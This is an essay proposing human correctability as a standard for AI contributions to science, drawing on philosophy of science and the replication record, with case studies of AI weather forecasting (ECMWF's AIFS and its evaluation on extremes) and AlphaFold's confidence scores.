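# Correctability by Human Investigators as a Criterion for AI's Part in Science

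## Correction in science and the proposed criterion

Correctability by human investigators is a proposed standard for judging scientific work that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced in whole or in part. Under this standard, scientists may accept such work when people now working in the field can find its errors by making and extending observations, and can get their corrections adopted. The standard applies to claims and does not specify how an AI system should reach them or whether anyone needs to follow its steps.

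AI systems now take part in every stage of research. They predict the shapes of proteins, suggest hypotheses, run experiments, analyse data and write papers. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes systems that make thousands of decisions without a person involved. An AI contribution is any part of a study that comes from an AI system, from a hypothesis to a line of proof. Human investigators are the living people who can make observations in a field, judge its claims and answer for their judgments. An observation is a reading of the world, by the senses or by an instrument, whose result the AI system under test does not determine.

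The parts of this standard are scattered across a century and a half of writing about how science works, and no single text contains them all. Following one correction from start to finish makes them easier to recognise.

### One correction, from claim to record

Nineteenth-century psychologists supposed that people cannot feel the difference between two weights when it is below a certain threshold, the "just noticeable difference". If so, someone comparing two weights that differ by less than the threshold can only guess, and should name the heavier one correctly half the time. In the 1880s the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow repeated the comparison many times, using shuffled cards to set the order of the weights so that habit and expectation could not influence the answers. However close the weights were, the rate of correct answers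 differed from one half. Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, cites the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler, who concluded that the experiment showed the threshold speculation to be false. Psychologists now use "just noticeable difference" to mean the difference that people detect on some agreed share of trials, often three quarters.

This correction depended on several conditions. The claim implied a number that an experiment could contradict. Peirce and Jastrow could take the readings themselves, without help from anyone who believed in thresholds. They published their procedure, so others could repeat it or look for a fault in it. They had the skill and patience for a long run of dull trials. Finally, the definition changed afterwards. People most easily forget this step, but a refutation that nobody acts on leaves the old claim in use.

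### Where the criterion comes from

Peirce (1877), in *Illustrations of the Logic of Science*, compared four ways in which people settle what to believe. They can cling to the opinion they have (tenacity), let an institution impose one (authority), or adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason (the a priori method). All three produce firm belief, but none lets its users discover that they are wrong, because the only test of the belief is whatever caused it. In the fourth, the method of science, belief depends on "something upon which our thinking has no effect". Peirce argued that only this method lets people discover that they have applied it badly. The comparison also applies fairly well to machines. A laboratory uses the method of authority if it accepts a program's output because the program has a good reputation, and the a priori method if it accepts the output because the explanation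 reads well.

Peirce later put the point in terms of correction. A conclusion may be wrong at any stage, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error", and the method he meant is testing a theory by experiment. Mayo treats this passage as the core of Peirce's account of science. In 1898 Peirce added a maxim, "do not block the way of inquiry", which Pelkey, in *Emptiness and desire in the first rule of logic*, identifies as the corollary of what Peirce called the first rule of logic. A claim that nobody can re-examine violates the maxim even if it is true.

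Peirce's *Logical Machines* (1887) examines two devices, built by William Stanley Jevons and Allan Marquand, that worked out the consequences of premises entered on keys. Peirce asked how much of thinking a machine could do and "what part of it must be left for the living mind." He saw two limits. The first was that a machine had no initiative. He thought it could not find its own problems or choose between procedures, and he could not see how to build one that would work through a certain geometry proof of 70 or 80 steps. The second was that a machine could do only what its maker designed it to do. Research agents now choose their own procedures for days at a time, so neither limit is a safe basis for a criterion.

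Peirce's remark in the same paper about a chemist's distilling flask has aged better. He counted the flask as a reasoning machine too, but one whose results depend on the laws of nature, not on those of the human mind. Its results can therefore contradict the chemist's predictions and those of the chemist's computer, and the criterion depends on this.

Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher best known for the idea that scientific theories must be falsifiable, described how scientists test a new theory. In a passage that Peebles quotes in *The physicists philosophy of physics*, scientists deduce predictions from the new theory, select especially those that the current theory contradicts, and compare them with experimental results. A false prediction counts against the theory that implied it. Popper also tied the objectivity of a scientific statement to whether different people can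 test it, so a discoverer's private conviction carries no weight, however strong it is.

The physicist Peebles thinks "falsification" is too blunt a description of what happens when a theory is found to fail. By the 1930s, physicists knew that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism failed inside the atom, but engineers rightly kept using it for transoceanic telegraph cables and electric streetcars. Quantum electrodynamics, which came later, contains Maxwell's theory as a limiting case. Many corrections similarly show where a claim stops holding, and a criterion based on correction has to count that as success.

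While Peirce and Popper wrote mainly about the logic of testing, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote about the people who do it. In a 1942 essay he listed four norms that hold the scientific community together. One was organized skepticism, under which scientists suspend judgment until the evidence is in and then examine every belief by the same empirical and logical standards, whoever holds it. "Organized" refers to habits that a whole profession keeps up, such as refereeing and open dispute, which can work even when individual scientists are vain or stubborn about their own results.

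In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the American philosopher Helen Longino argued that a community must meet four conditions for criticism to be effective. It needs recognised places to publish criticism, and standards that critics and defenders share. Its members must respond to criticism rather than merely tolerate it, so that beliefs change over time as objections succeed. This third condition is often called uptake. Finally, intellectual authority must be spread equally among qualified people, so that no one wins an argument by rank. Longino later relaxed the last condition to a "tempered" equality that allows for differences in expertise.

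### The criterion and its five conditions

Put together, these sources give the following criterion. An AI contribution is acceptable in science to the extent that living investigators can find it wrong by making and extending observations, and can get it changed. The breakdown into five conditions is this reference's own, and another author might well divide the matter differently:

1. Some observation could contradict the claim.
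2. People can make that observation without relying on the AI system that produced the claim.
3. People can trace the work, through a stored record of data, code, prompts and intermediate results.
4. Enough skilled people have the time to check.
5. A correction changes the published record and the later use of the claim.

The first condition comes from Popper and the last from Longino. The second restates Peirce's demand for something that thinking cannot affect, and it needs care in practice because almost every modern instrument contains software. A telescope with a computer inside it still yields an observation that meets the condition. The problem arises when one system both makes a prediction and turns the raw signal into the measurement that confirms it, since a single fault could then produce both the prediction and its apparent confirmation. The best protection is to measure the same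 quantity by an independent method. Peirce's illustration, which Peebles quotes, was the speed of light. One investigator could get it from the transits of Venus and the aberration of the stars, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and a third from Fizeau's laboratory method, and their answers converged as each method improved.

A calculation shows why the third condition matters. Suppose researchers compare women who took hormone replacement therapy with women who did not, look at 20 different outcomes, and publish the one that shows a statistically significant benefit at the 5 per cent level. If the therapy has no effect and the 20 tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The second part of *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* gives the same figure. A reader who sees only the published comparison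 will think the risk of a false alarm is 5 per cent. Nothing in the paper is untrue, and only the record of the other 19 comparisons exposes the problem. An agent that tries ten thousand configurations overnight creates the same problem on a larger scale.

The fourth condition has the least philosophical precedent. Peirce assumed a community of inquirers with indefinite time, and by relying on "the long run" he took a lot of unpaid work for granted. This condition is also the most vulnerable to AI because of the volume of output AI can produce.

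All five are matters of degree. Contradicting a claim may take a billion-dollar experiment, or a record may be changed in one database but not in the forty that copied from it.

### Reliability, transparency, understanding and control

Correctability is easy to confuse with other properties people want from AI systems, such as reliability, which is how often a system's outputs are right on cases of a given kind. A system could be right in 99 cases out of 100 but give people no way to tell which case is wrong. Another might be wrong a third of the time and do little harm because people discover every mistake by the next day. The two properties are connected, since people learn how reliable a system is only by checking some of its outputs. But good results on the checked cases are weak evidence about cases of a different kind.

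Transparency concerns the inside of the system. A system is opaque when people cannot follow the steps by which it reached its output. The output of an entirely opaque network may still be simple to test, as when laboratories compare AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with measured ones, whereas a company can publish all of its code without anyone reading it. *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes a discussion among more than 20 physicists, reports that some subfields already tolerate black boxes. In lattice field theory, for instance, the aim is to compute numerical solutions efficiently, so a method that does this is welcome even if nobody can interpret it. Mo reaches a similar conclusion through Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August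 Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but chemists accepted it because of the evidence and did not need to examine how he had thought of it.

People understand a result when they can explain it, say where it would fail and apply it to new cases. They can correct a result without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, but at any time in those years a trial could have shown whether it worked. Physicists, on the other hand, may understand a theory thoroughly but have no accelerator powerful enough to test it. Understanding does help people guess where an error might be, which makes correction easier. Whether science should insist on understanding for other reasons is a separate dispute.

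Correctability is a property of a claim, and a claim can have it even if the system that made it belongs to a rival or no longer exists. It differs from control, which is the power to direct or stop a system. Switching off a faulty system does not correct its false claims, which stay in journals, databases and the arguments of people who relied on them. Correctability also differs from corrigibility, the term writers on AI safety use for a system's readiness to let people modify it or shut it down.

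### Laudan's objection and Mayo's reply

Calling science self-correcting implies that it does more than discover mistakes, and the philosopher Larry Laudan thought Peirce had not shown that it does. Laudan's *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* requires a self-correcting method to (a) eventually reject false hypotheses and (b) replace them with something truer. Statistical estimation does both, because a larger sample exposes a poor estimate of a proportion and supplies a better one in the same step. Laudan objected that the testing of theories does only (a). It can show that a theory is false, but it "specifies no technique for generating an alternative" nearer to the truth. The weights experiment supports his objection, since it ruled out the threshold but did not supply another account of sensation.

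Peirce's defenders have answered in different ways. Nicholas Rescher thought it wrong to expect a routine for producing better theories, and attributed their production to all the methods of science acting together. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, goes further by revising the requirements. She strengthens (a) by requiring that a test have a high probability of rejecting a false hypothesis, where Laudan had asked only that rejection come eventually. She replaces (b) with two requirements. A method must detect errors well enough that a determined search that finds none yields knowledge. It must also provide a way to check its own assumptions and allow for any that turn out to be false.

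Mayo calls a test of this quality a severe test. A hypothesis H passes a severe test with data x if x agrees with H and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well with H if H were false. In her example, a randomly chosen half of the women in a trial receive hormone replacement therapy. The null hypothesis is that the therapy adds no risk of cancer. The p-value is the probability of a larger difference in cancer rates between the groups than the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is 0.01, a trial of a therapy that adds no risk would show a smaller difference 99 times in 100, so the claim that the therapy raises the risk passes with a severity of 0.99. The result might still be a fluke, but then further trials will rarely reproduce so large a difference, which will reveal the error.

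The other extreme is what Peirce called the "pooh-pooh argument", that H may stand because nobody has found anything wrong with it. Peirce allowed that people cannot get through ordinary life without this argument, but he excluded it from science. A lack of criticism supports H only if critics would probably have noticed a fault.

Mayo does not give Laudan the routine he wanted for finding better theories. She denies that scientific method needs one to count as error-correcting, so her reply changes the subject as much as it refutes him. Laudan (1997) responded to papers by Mayo and by Hellman in *How About Bust?*, whose subtitle gives its aim as factoring explanatory power back into the evaluation of theories.

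Mayo's narrower sense of correction is enough for the criterion, though. A field is better off without a false claim even when it has nothing to replace it with, and Maxwell's theory stayed useful for years between the discovery of its limits and the arrival of its successor. Mayo's strengthening of (a) does make the criterion more demanding. If it is merely possible that somebody will one day catch an error in an AI contribution, the contribution has passed only the pooh-pooh argument. The five conditions have to hold firmly enough that an error would probably have been found by now. AI also changes the balance of the old dispute, because AI systems quickly produce large numbers of new hypotheses, the half of correction that Laudan found missing. The detection of errors, which both sides took for granted, then becomes the scarce part.

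### How well human science corrects itself

The best-known measurement comes from psychology. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of researchers, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from psychology journals. As Mo notes, only 36 per cent of the replications gave a statistically significant result, whereas nearly all of the original studies had done so. The other 64 per cent of the original claims are not necessarily false, because a replication can miss a real effect through bad luck, a small sample or a change in the conditions. But the project does show that the results had stood in the journals since 2008 without the field's ordinary work establishing which of them would hold up. Finding out took a special effort by hundreds of people.

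Replication has also gone poorly in cancer biology. Gwern's essay *The Replication Crisis* recounts that C. Glenn Begley failed to replicate 47 of 53 articles on cancer from leading journals. A later, more systematic project, which Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 of them. None of the 193 had a published description full enough for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors for more, so the criterion's third condition had failed before any experiment was repeated. Many authors did not help. Where the team did repeat an experiment that had shown a positive effect, the typical effect was 85 per cent smaller than in the original.

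Mo also cites a *Nature* survey in which more than 70 per cent of about 1,500 scientists said that they had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer such surveys, and a scientist who had failed only once in a whole career would be counted in the 70 per cent.

John Ioannidis, a physician and critic of research methods at Stanford, has given reasons to expect figures like these. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), he argues that correction happens only where people attempt replications and do them without bias. A sound replication can expose a false finding, but a replication can also share the original's bias and confirm a fallacy, or wrongly overturn a true result. In many fields no one attempts replications, so false findings go unchallenged. Ioannidis suspects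 that confirmed and unchallenged fallacies may make up most of the circulating evidence in several fields, including many areas of psychology. The materials needed to check a finding also tend to be lost. Few papers come with usable data, protocols and code, and he describes most papers as "synoptic advertisements of the actual research".

Ioannidis sees very little force in the usual argument that science must be getting things right because aeroplanes fly and people live longer. These successes don't show what proportion of results are wrong. If correct results multiply while wrong ones multiply faster, the credibility of science as a whole falls even as the technology improves. He wrote this about human researchers who compete for novelty, but it applies to any source that can raise a field's output without raising the number of people who check it.

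Even when somebody finds an error, the record changes slowly. R. Grant Steen and colleagues calculated in 2013 that papers were retracted an average of about 33 months after publication. The average was about 24 months for papers published after 2002, but it was lower partly because the count did not yet include recent papers that would take longer to retract. Later researchers' use of retracted papers changes even more slowly. In 2021, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction, and only about 5 per cent of the passages acknowledged the retraction. Under the fifth condition, most of those corrections had barely happened.

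### What standard is fair

Given this record, it would be unreasonable to reject an AI contribution because its errors might go unnoticed for years. The same is true of human contributions, so editors who applied such a rule evenly would have to reject those too. The physicists whose discussion Thais and colleagues summarise hold that the validity of a prediction in physics does not depend on who makes it, and Merton's organized skepticism supports the same view. This favours applying the same five conditions to people and machines.

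Mo gives the main reason for treating AI agents and human scientists differently. People cannot fully explain their own reasoning either, but colleagues accept their explanations because of three social mechanisms. A scientist who gives bad explanations loses reputation, one who cheats can lose a career, and colleagues can question anyone further. An AI agent has no reputation or career to lose, and its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached the result. Mo concludes that a detailed record of the work, captured automatically as the work proceeds, must replace social accountability for AI.

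This seems right about the trace, but it probably overstates how well the human arrangements work. Reputation and the fear of sanctions applied to every study in the psychology project, and to the cancer papers that nobody could repeat from their own descriptions. A person also usually signs the paper, and Mo's proposals keep that person accountable for whatever the agent contributed. A fair conclusion, more modest than a double standard, is that AI work should not inherit the presumption that someone could reconstruct it on request, since that presumption has often been false for human work. It would be good if editors then asked human authors for better records as well.

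Volume is harder to deal with. Mo estimates that the gap between scientific output and the capacity to check it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. The estimate extrapolates from the length of tasks AI agents can complete, which had been doubling every four to seven months, and assumes that human checking stays constant. Task length doesn't measure the number of claims produced, so the factor itself deserves little confidence. Even a much smaller factor would cause trouble, as an example with invented numbers shows.

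Suppose a field publishes 1,000 claims a year, 40 per cent of them are wrong, and its members can check 250, chosen at random. They will find about 100 of the 400 errors. Now suppose AI systems raise the output to 10,000 claims and halve the error rate to 20 per cent, while the number of checks stays at 250. The checkers will find about 50 of the 2,000 errors. The share of errors corrected falls from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent, but the literature improves, because about 20 per cent of the remaining claims are wrong, compared with 33 per cent before.

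The 250 checks are enough to estimate the new error rate to within a few percentage points, so people would know how far to trust the literature as a whole, but not which 1,950 claims to stop using. That may not matter much to someone who needs an average over thousands of results, but it matters a great deal to someone about to give a patient a drug based on a single result.

Mo objects that using AI systems to do the checking only moves the problem to another system, since each checker needs its own checker and the series has to end in human judgment. The objection is sound when one system just reads another's work, but weaker when the checking system proposes a measurement that people can make themselves, because the series then ends in a measured result and people have to judge only that result.

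## AI weather forecasts tested daily against measurements

Weather is measured routinely, so by Friday everyone can see how far a temperature forecast for Thursday was from the measured value. AI models have been tested this way alongside older forecasting methods for several years, so weather forecasting should be among the fields most favourable to the criterion.

### How a learned model forecasts

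Since the 1950s, weather centres have made forecasts by solving the equations of physics for the motion, heat and moisture of the air, step by step, on a grid. A learned model replaces those equations with a neural network, whose makers adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, until it reproduces past weather well. The past weather comes from a reanalysis, a reconstruction that uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between decades of readings. Most makers use ERA5, the reanalysis produced by the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

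In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. A program compares this prediction with the reanalysis for that time, changes the parameters slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. To make a real forecast, meteorologists start the network from their best estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which they call the analysis. The network then uses each output as its next input, so sixty steps produce a 15-day forecast.

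ECMWF runs a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), alongside a machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS Single, which gives one forecast, entered service in February 2025. AIFS ENS followed in July and gives an ensemble, a set of about 50 slightly different forecasts from which users can estimate probabilities. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the ensemble model has 229 million parameters and that ECMWF trained it on ERA5 for 1979 to 2017 and on its own daily analyses for 2016 to 2023. The model is opaque because nobody can follow a forecast through that many parameters.

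The AIFS is also usually more accurate than the physics-based IFS. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AIFS models' errors several days ahead were typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than those of the IFS. Rain forecasts were about 10 per cent better, which gives between half a day and a day of extra warning. The AIFS also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it made the cyclones too weak, and its intensity errors were generally larger. A second version followed in May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave height forecasts have about 10 per cent less error than those of the newest IFS when checked against satellite altimeter measurements.

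### One cycle of correction

Suppose the AIFS uses conditions at midnight on Monday to forecast Saturday's weather. On Saturday, weather stations record temperature, wind and rain near the ground, balloons carry instruments up through the atmosphere, and satellites measure radiation from below. Computers subtract the readings from the forecast, and meteorologists combine the differences into a score.

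The most common score is the root mean square error. For example, the atmosphere might look much the same on ten summer mornings, with the afternoon temperature reaching 30 °C on nine of those days and 40 °C on the tenth. A model that forecasts 31 °C every time is wrong by 1 degree on nine days and by 9 degrees on the tenth. The mean squared error is (9 × 1 + 81) / 10 = 9, and its square root is 3 degrees. Any other fixed forecast would score worse, including a higher one that came closer on the tenth day, because the average of the outcomes always gives the smallest mean squared error.

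A fault in the first AIFS shows how a score, or evidence more informative than a score, leads to a repair. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes false rain that accumulated in the forecasts day after day at the same few grid points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, under high pressure and cloudless skies. It was usually a millimetre or two a day but sometimes as much as 25. In slides that call the fault "Rain Pox", ECMWF (2026) traced it to a physically baseless link the network had learned between soil moisture and rain. A new version of the IFS had changed the soil moisture values from which the AIFS starts, and because of this link the AIFS forecast showers from the new values.

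ECMWF made an emergency fix to the soil moisture fields of the IFS on 14 May 2025. It also retrained the AIFS with a hundredth of the previous weight on soil moisture, and the corrected version replaced the old one on 31 July, about five months after the launch. Journals usually take far longer to retract a paper, though a forecasting centre can fix its own errors directly.

People who knew that rain does not fall from a clear sky noticed the spots on rainfall maps. Anyone who looked only at the average scores could have missed the problem, because the retrained model had about the same overall skill as the faulty one. Understanding the weather made the correction quicker, even though nobody understood the network.

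The second version involved a similar judgment. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept a slightly higher root mean square error in exchange for forecasts that are less smooth than the first version's and therefore more like real weather. Clare and colleagues also report that the new model correctly reproduces the large tropical circulation of rising and sinking air, which its predecessor did not, but that this did not directly improve its scores. In both cases meteorologists decided what counted as an error, and they could use the daily measurements to argue about it.

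### What daily testing misses

AI weather models are tested on ordinary weather every day but rarely on catastrophic storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5 per cent of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's squared error were the same everywhere and then doubled inside cyclones, its global mean squared error would rise by only about half a per cent, which would be easy to miss among ordinary month-to-month differences.

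Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. The researchers created one by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained one set of models on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and a second on the same data without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a third set, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested all three sets on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hectopascals.

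The three sets of models scored about equally well on global weather and storm tracks, so a forecaster could not have known from the daily scores which models to distrust. The models trained without strong storms barely took the pressure below 980 hPa, and when they started from a storm that was already severe, they forecast that it would weaken. Their output contained no sign of the problem. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it showed a moderate storm.

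Versions of the model trained without the strong storms of only one ocean basin did much better there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The finding is therefore less bleak, since a storm without precedent in one basin may have precedents in another. The experiment used one model and one type of event, and Sun and colleagues only speculate that the result extends to others.

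Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study on real records, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a grid cell broke its 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. The 2020 data alone included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many of these were the same event in neighbouring cells. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, the high-resolution forecast from the IFS, on ordinary days. But HRES had smaller errors on the record events at nearly all lead times, and the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken.

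Within six months, other meteorologists, and Zhang too, had shown how much this apparent limit on AI forecasting depends on the choice of score. In the example of the ten mornings, suppose a rival model forecasts 40 °C every day. Its root mean square error is about 9.5 degrees, roughly three times the first model's. Yet if the examiner scores only the record-breaking day, the rival is exactly right and the first model is 9 degrees out. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of it and ran a second test on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES again did better.

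In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then compared HRES with three AI models on the same records from 2022, using several scores. HRES again did better when they scored only the records that occurred. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

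| Model | Share of records missed | False alarms among record forecasts | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES forecasts too many heat records and the AI models forecast too few. Neither score is neutral. The one that favours the AI models penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and a city that opens cooling centres might well prefer the opposite weighting. Once Biegert and colleagues separated these tendencies to overpredict or underpredict records from the information in the forecasts, most of the difference between the models disappeared.

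Ensembles avoid much of the difficulty because they give the probability of a record rather than a single temperature. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the physics-based IFS ensemble for 2022. It evaluates forecasts of whether records would occur mainly by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record was broken and 0 if not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's score for heat records by 24 per cent, and GenCast by 21 per cent. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

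Zhang's finding therefore holds for single forecasts scored in one way, and it does not show how AI models perform in general. But Wessel and colleagues studied only one variable in one year, and they say their results do not rule out a failure to extrapolate.

Storm intensity remains the clearer weakness. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a cyclone's location better than the IFS ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were still too weak. This is partly because of the training data, since ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training. For storms of 2023 and 2024, their model's average error in position five days ahead was 230 km, against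 370 km for the IFS ensemble, and it forecast intensity more accurately than a specialised American hurricane model. They retrained it for each test year on everything up to the end of the year before, so the result is little evidence of how well it would forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

Frequent feedback therefore corrects the errors that occur frequently. To catch rarer errors, people have to think of the possible failure first and build a test for it, as Sun and colleagues did when they withheld the storms. This takes skilled people's time, which is the criterion's fourth condition, even in a field where new measurements arrive every day.

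### Whether the measurements are independent

A sceptic may object that the "truth" in many of these tests comes partly from a model. No network of instruments covers every grid point, so meteorologists use data assimilation, which blends new readings with a recent short forecast to produce the analysis. For a single temperature the rule is

analysis = forecast + *w* × (reading − forecast), where *w* = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_r²).

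Here σ_f is the typical error of the forecast and σ_r is the typical error of the reading. If the forecast is 20 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 23 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, then *w* is 4/5 and the analysis is 22.4 °C. ECMWF solves a far larger version of this problem, in which each reading also adjusts the estimates around it, and the analysis equals the forecast wherever no reading has any influence.

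The objection is a serious one for rare events. Wessel and colleagues compared two datasets commonly treated as the truth for 2022, ERA5 and the analysis from which HRES forecasts start. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Models tuned on one dataset did best when scored against it and lost much of their advantage when scored against the other. Lang and Magnusson found a related effect in the first days of a forecast. The AIFS ensemble could look worse than the IFS when they scored both against the IFS's own analysis, but not when they used measurements from balloons and ground stations. The second version of AIFS's temperature errors over the Arctic rose by 30 per cent when scored against the new analysis that came with it, and Chantry and colleagues found such losses of accuracy less evident against observations.

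Direct measurements helped to settle each case. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations and found that WeatherNext 2 still outperformed the physics-based forecasts, by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours. Both kinds of model often fell short of the station records, about half of which were higher than every member of the AI ensembles and more than 60 per cent higher than every member of the physics-based IFS ensemble.

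So far a physics-based system has done the blending for the AIFS, so the analysis is partly independent of the model being tested. That independence would be lost if the AIFS supplied the forecast in the blend. In the example above, its error is 3 degrees against the thermometer but only 2.4 against an analysis that contains its own forecast. Without a thermometer nearby, the measured error would be zero, and the false value would enter the training data for the next version. Assimilation systems also reject readings that lie too far from the forecast, because instruments break. If the AIFS supplied that forecast, the system could discard readings that correctly contradict it, so a centre that uses the AIFS this way should keep the rejected readings where people can examine them.

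ECMWF is also working on a model that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis in between, and *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress so far. This design removes one source of circularity, provided that people score the forecasts against readings.

Some readings are more independent than others. A thermometer, a rain gauge or a balloon's sensor responds to the air around it, whatever the AIFS predicted. Past readings from the same stations contributed to the training data, but tomorrow's reading can still differ from the forecast. Satellites measure radiation, which software has to convert into temperature or humidity, so the raw radiation counts are a safer record than the converted values. Many cyclone intensities in the historical databases are experts' estimates from satellite pictures. None of these readings or estimates comes from the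 AI model under test, so they all meet the second condition, but an error in the shared software or in the experts' habits could cause errors in every model at once.

Astronomers depend even more on machines they cannot inspect. *Why do we do astrophysics?* (Hogg, 2026) gives the example of Gaia, the European spacecraft that measured the positions and distances of more than a billion stars. After the design stage, the contractor EADS built, launched and operated it without the involvement of research astronomers. Even the scientists who process the data have to reverse-engineer some of the spacecraft's decisions about which parts of its view to send to the ground. Hogg calls astronomers "just end users", leading into a separate argument about policy.

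Investigators can test an instrument from outside, so the criterion does not require them to build and run it themselves. Much of modern astronomy would fail if it did. Quasars, for example, are so distant that their parallax, the apparent shift from which the Gaia spacecraft derives distance, should be zero. In the 2018 data it averaged about −0.03 milliarcseconds, which revealed a small systematic error that astronomers could then allow for. They could not correct in this way for anything that the spacecraft's onboard selection left out of its transmissions.

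The supply of readings also depends on budgets. In March 2025 the US National Weather Service, short of staff, suspended balloon launches at Omaha and Rapid City and cut them from two a day to one at six other sites. Forecasting centres estimate how much such data improve forecasts by rerunning past forecasts without them. When ECMWF did this in 2019 for the automatic reports that airliners send, short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising height became up to 15 per cent worse. Such experiments do not measure how much harder it becomes to check forecasts when readings are lost. Without balloon launches from Omaha, forecasts for the air above the city may get worse, and forecasters have fewer readings with which to detect the change.

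## AlphaFold's unexplained predictions and the measurements that test them

Biologists will never check most of the predictions of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Measuring one shape can take months or years, and the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute built with Google DeepMind, offers more than 260 million predicted ones. Nobody can explain how the network arrived at any of them. Debates about AlphaFold often treat these as one problem. The shortage of measurements limits how many errors people can find, while philosophers disagree about whether the lack of an explanation matters.

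### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. In water the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do and which drugs will attach to it. Laboratories measure these shapes mostly by X-ray crystallography or electron microscopy. A crystallographer grows a crystal of the protein, records how it scatters X-rays, computes a map of where the electrons are concentrated, and fits a model of the atoms into the map. The results go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive started in 1971.

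AlphaFold predicts the coordinates of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind trained the second version, AlphaFold2, on the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 structures in 2020. The network also receives similar sequences from other organisms. When two parts of a chain touch, a mutation in one tends to occur together with a compensating mutation in the other, so these sequences contain clues about which parts lie close together. The network uses the clues to predict positions, then refines its prediction by feeding it back in as input several times. AlphaFold3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

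AlphaFold gave biologists the shapes of proteins without a theory of how they fold. *Starting at Go*, an essay on AlphaFold's success, compares it to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. A crystallographer can find a misplaced atom in a predicted structure without such an explanation, though some writers want scientists to insist on one as well.

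### A score for its own errors

AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the amino acid's predicted surroundings would match a measured structure.

The underlying comparison uses the distances in the measured structure between one amino acid and its neighbours within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the shares of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If an amino acid has 20 neighbours and the prediction reproduces 12, 16, 18 and 20 of the distances at the four tolerances, the shares are 60, 80, 90 and 100 per cent and the score is 82.5.

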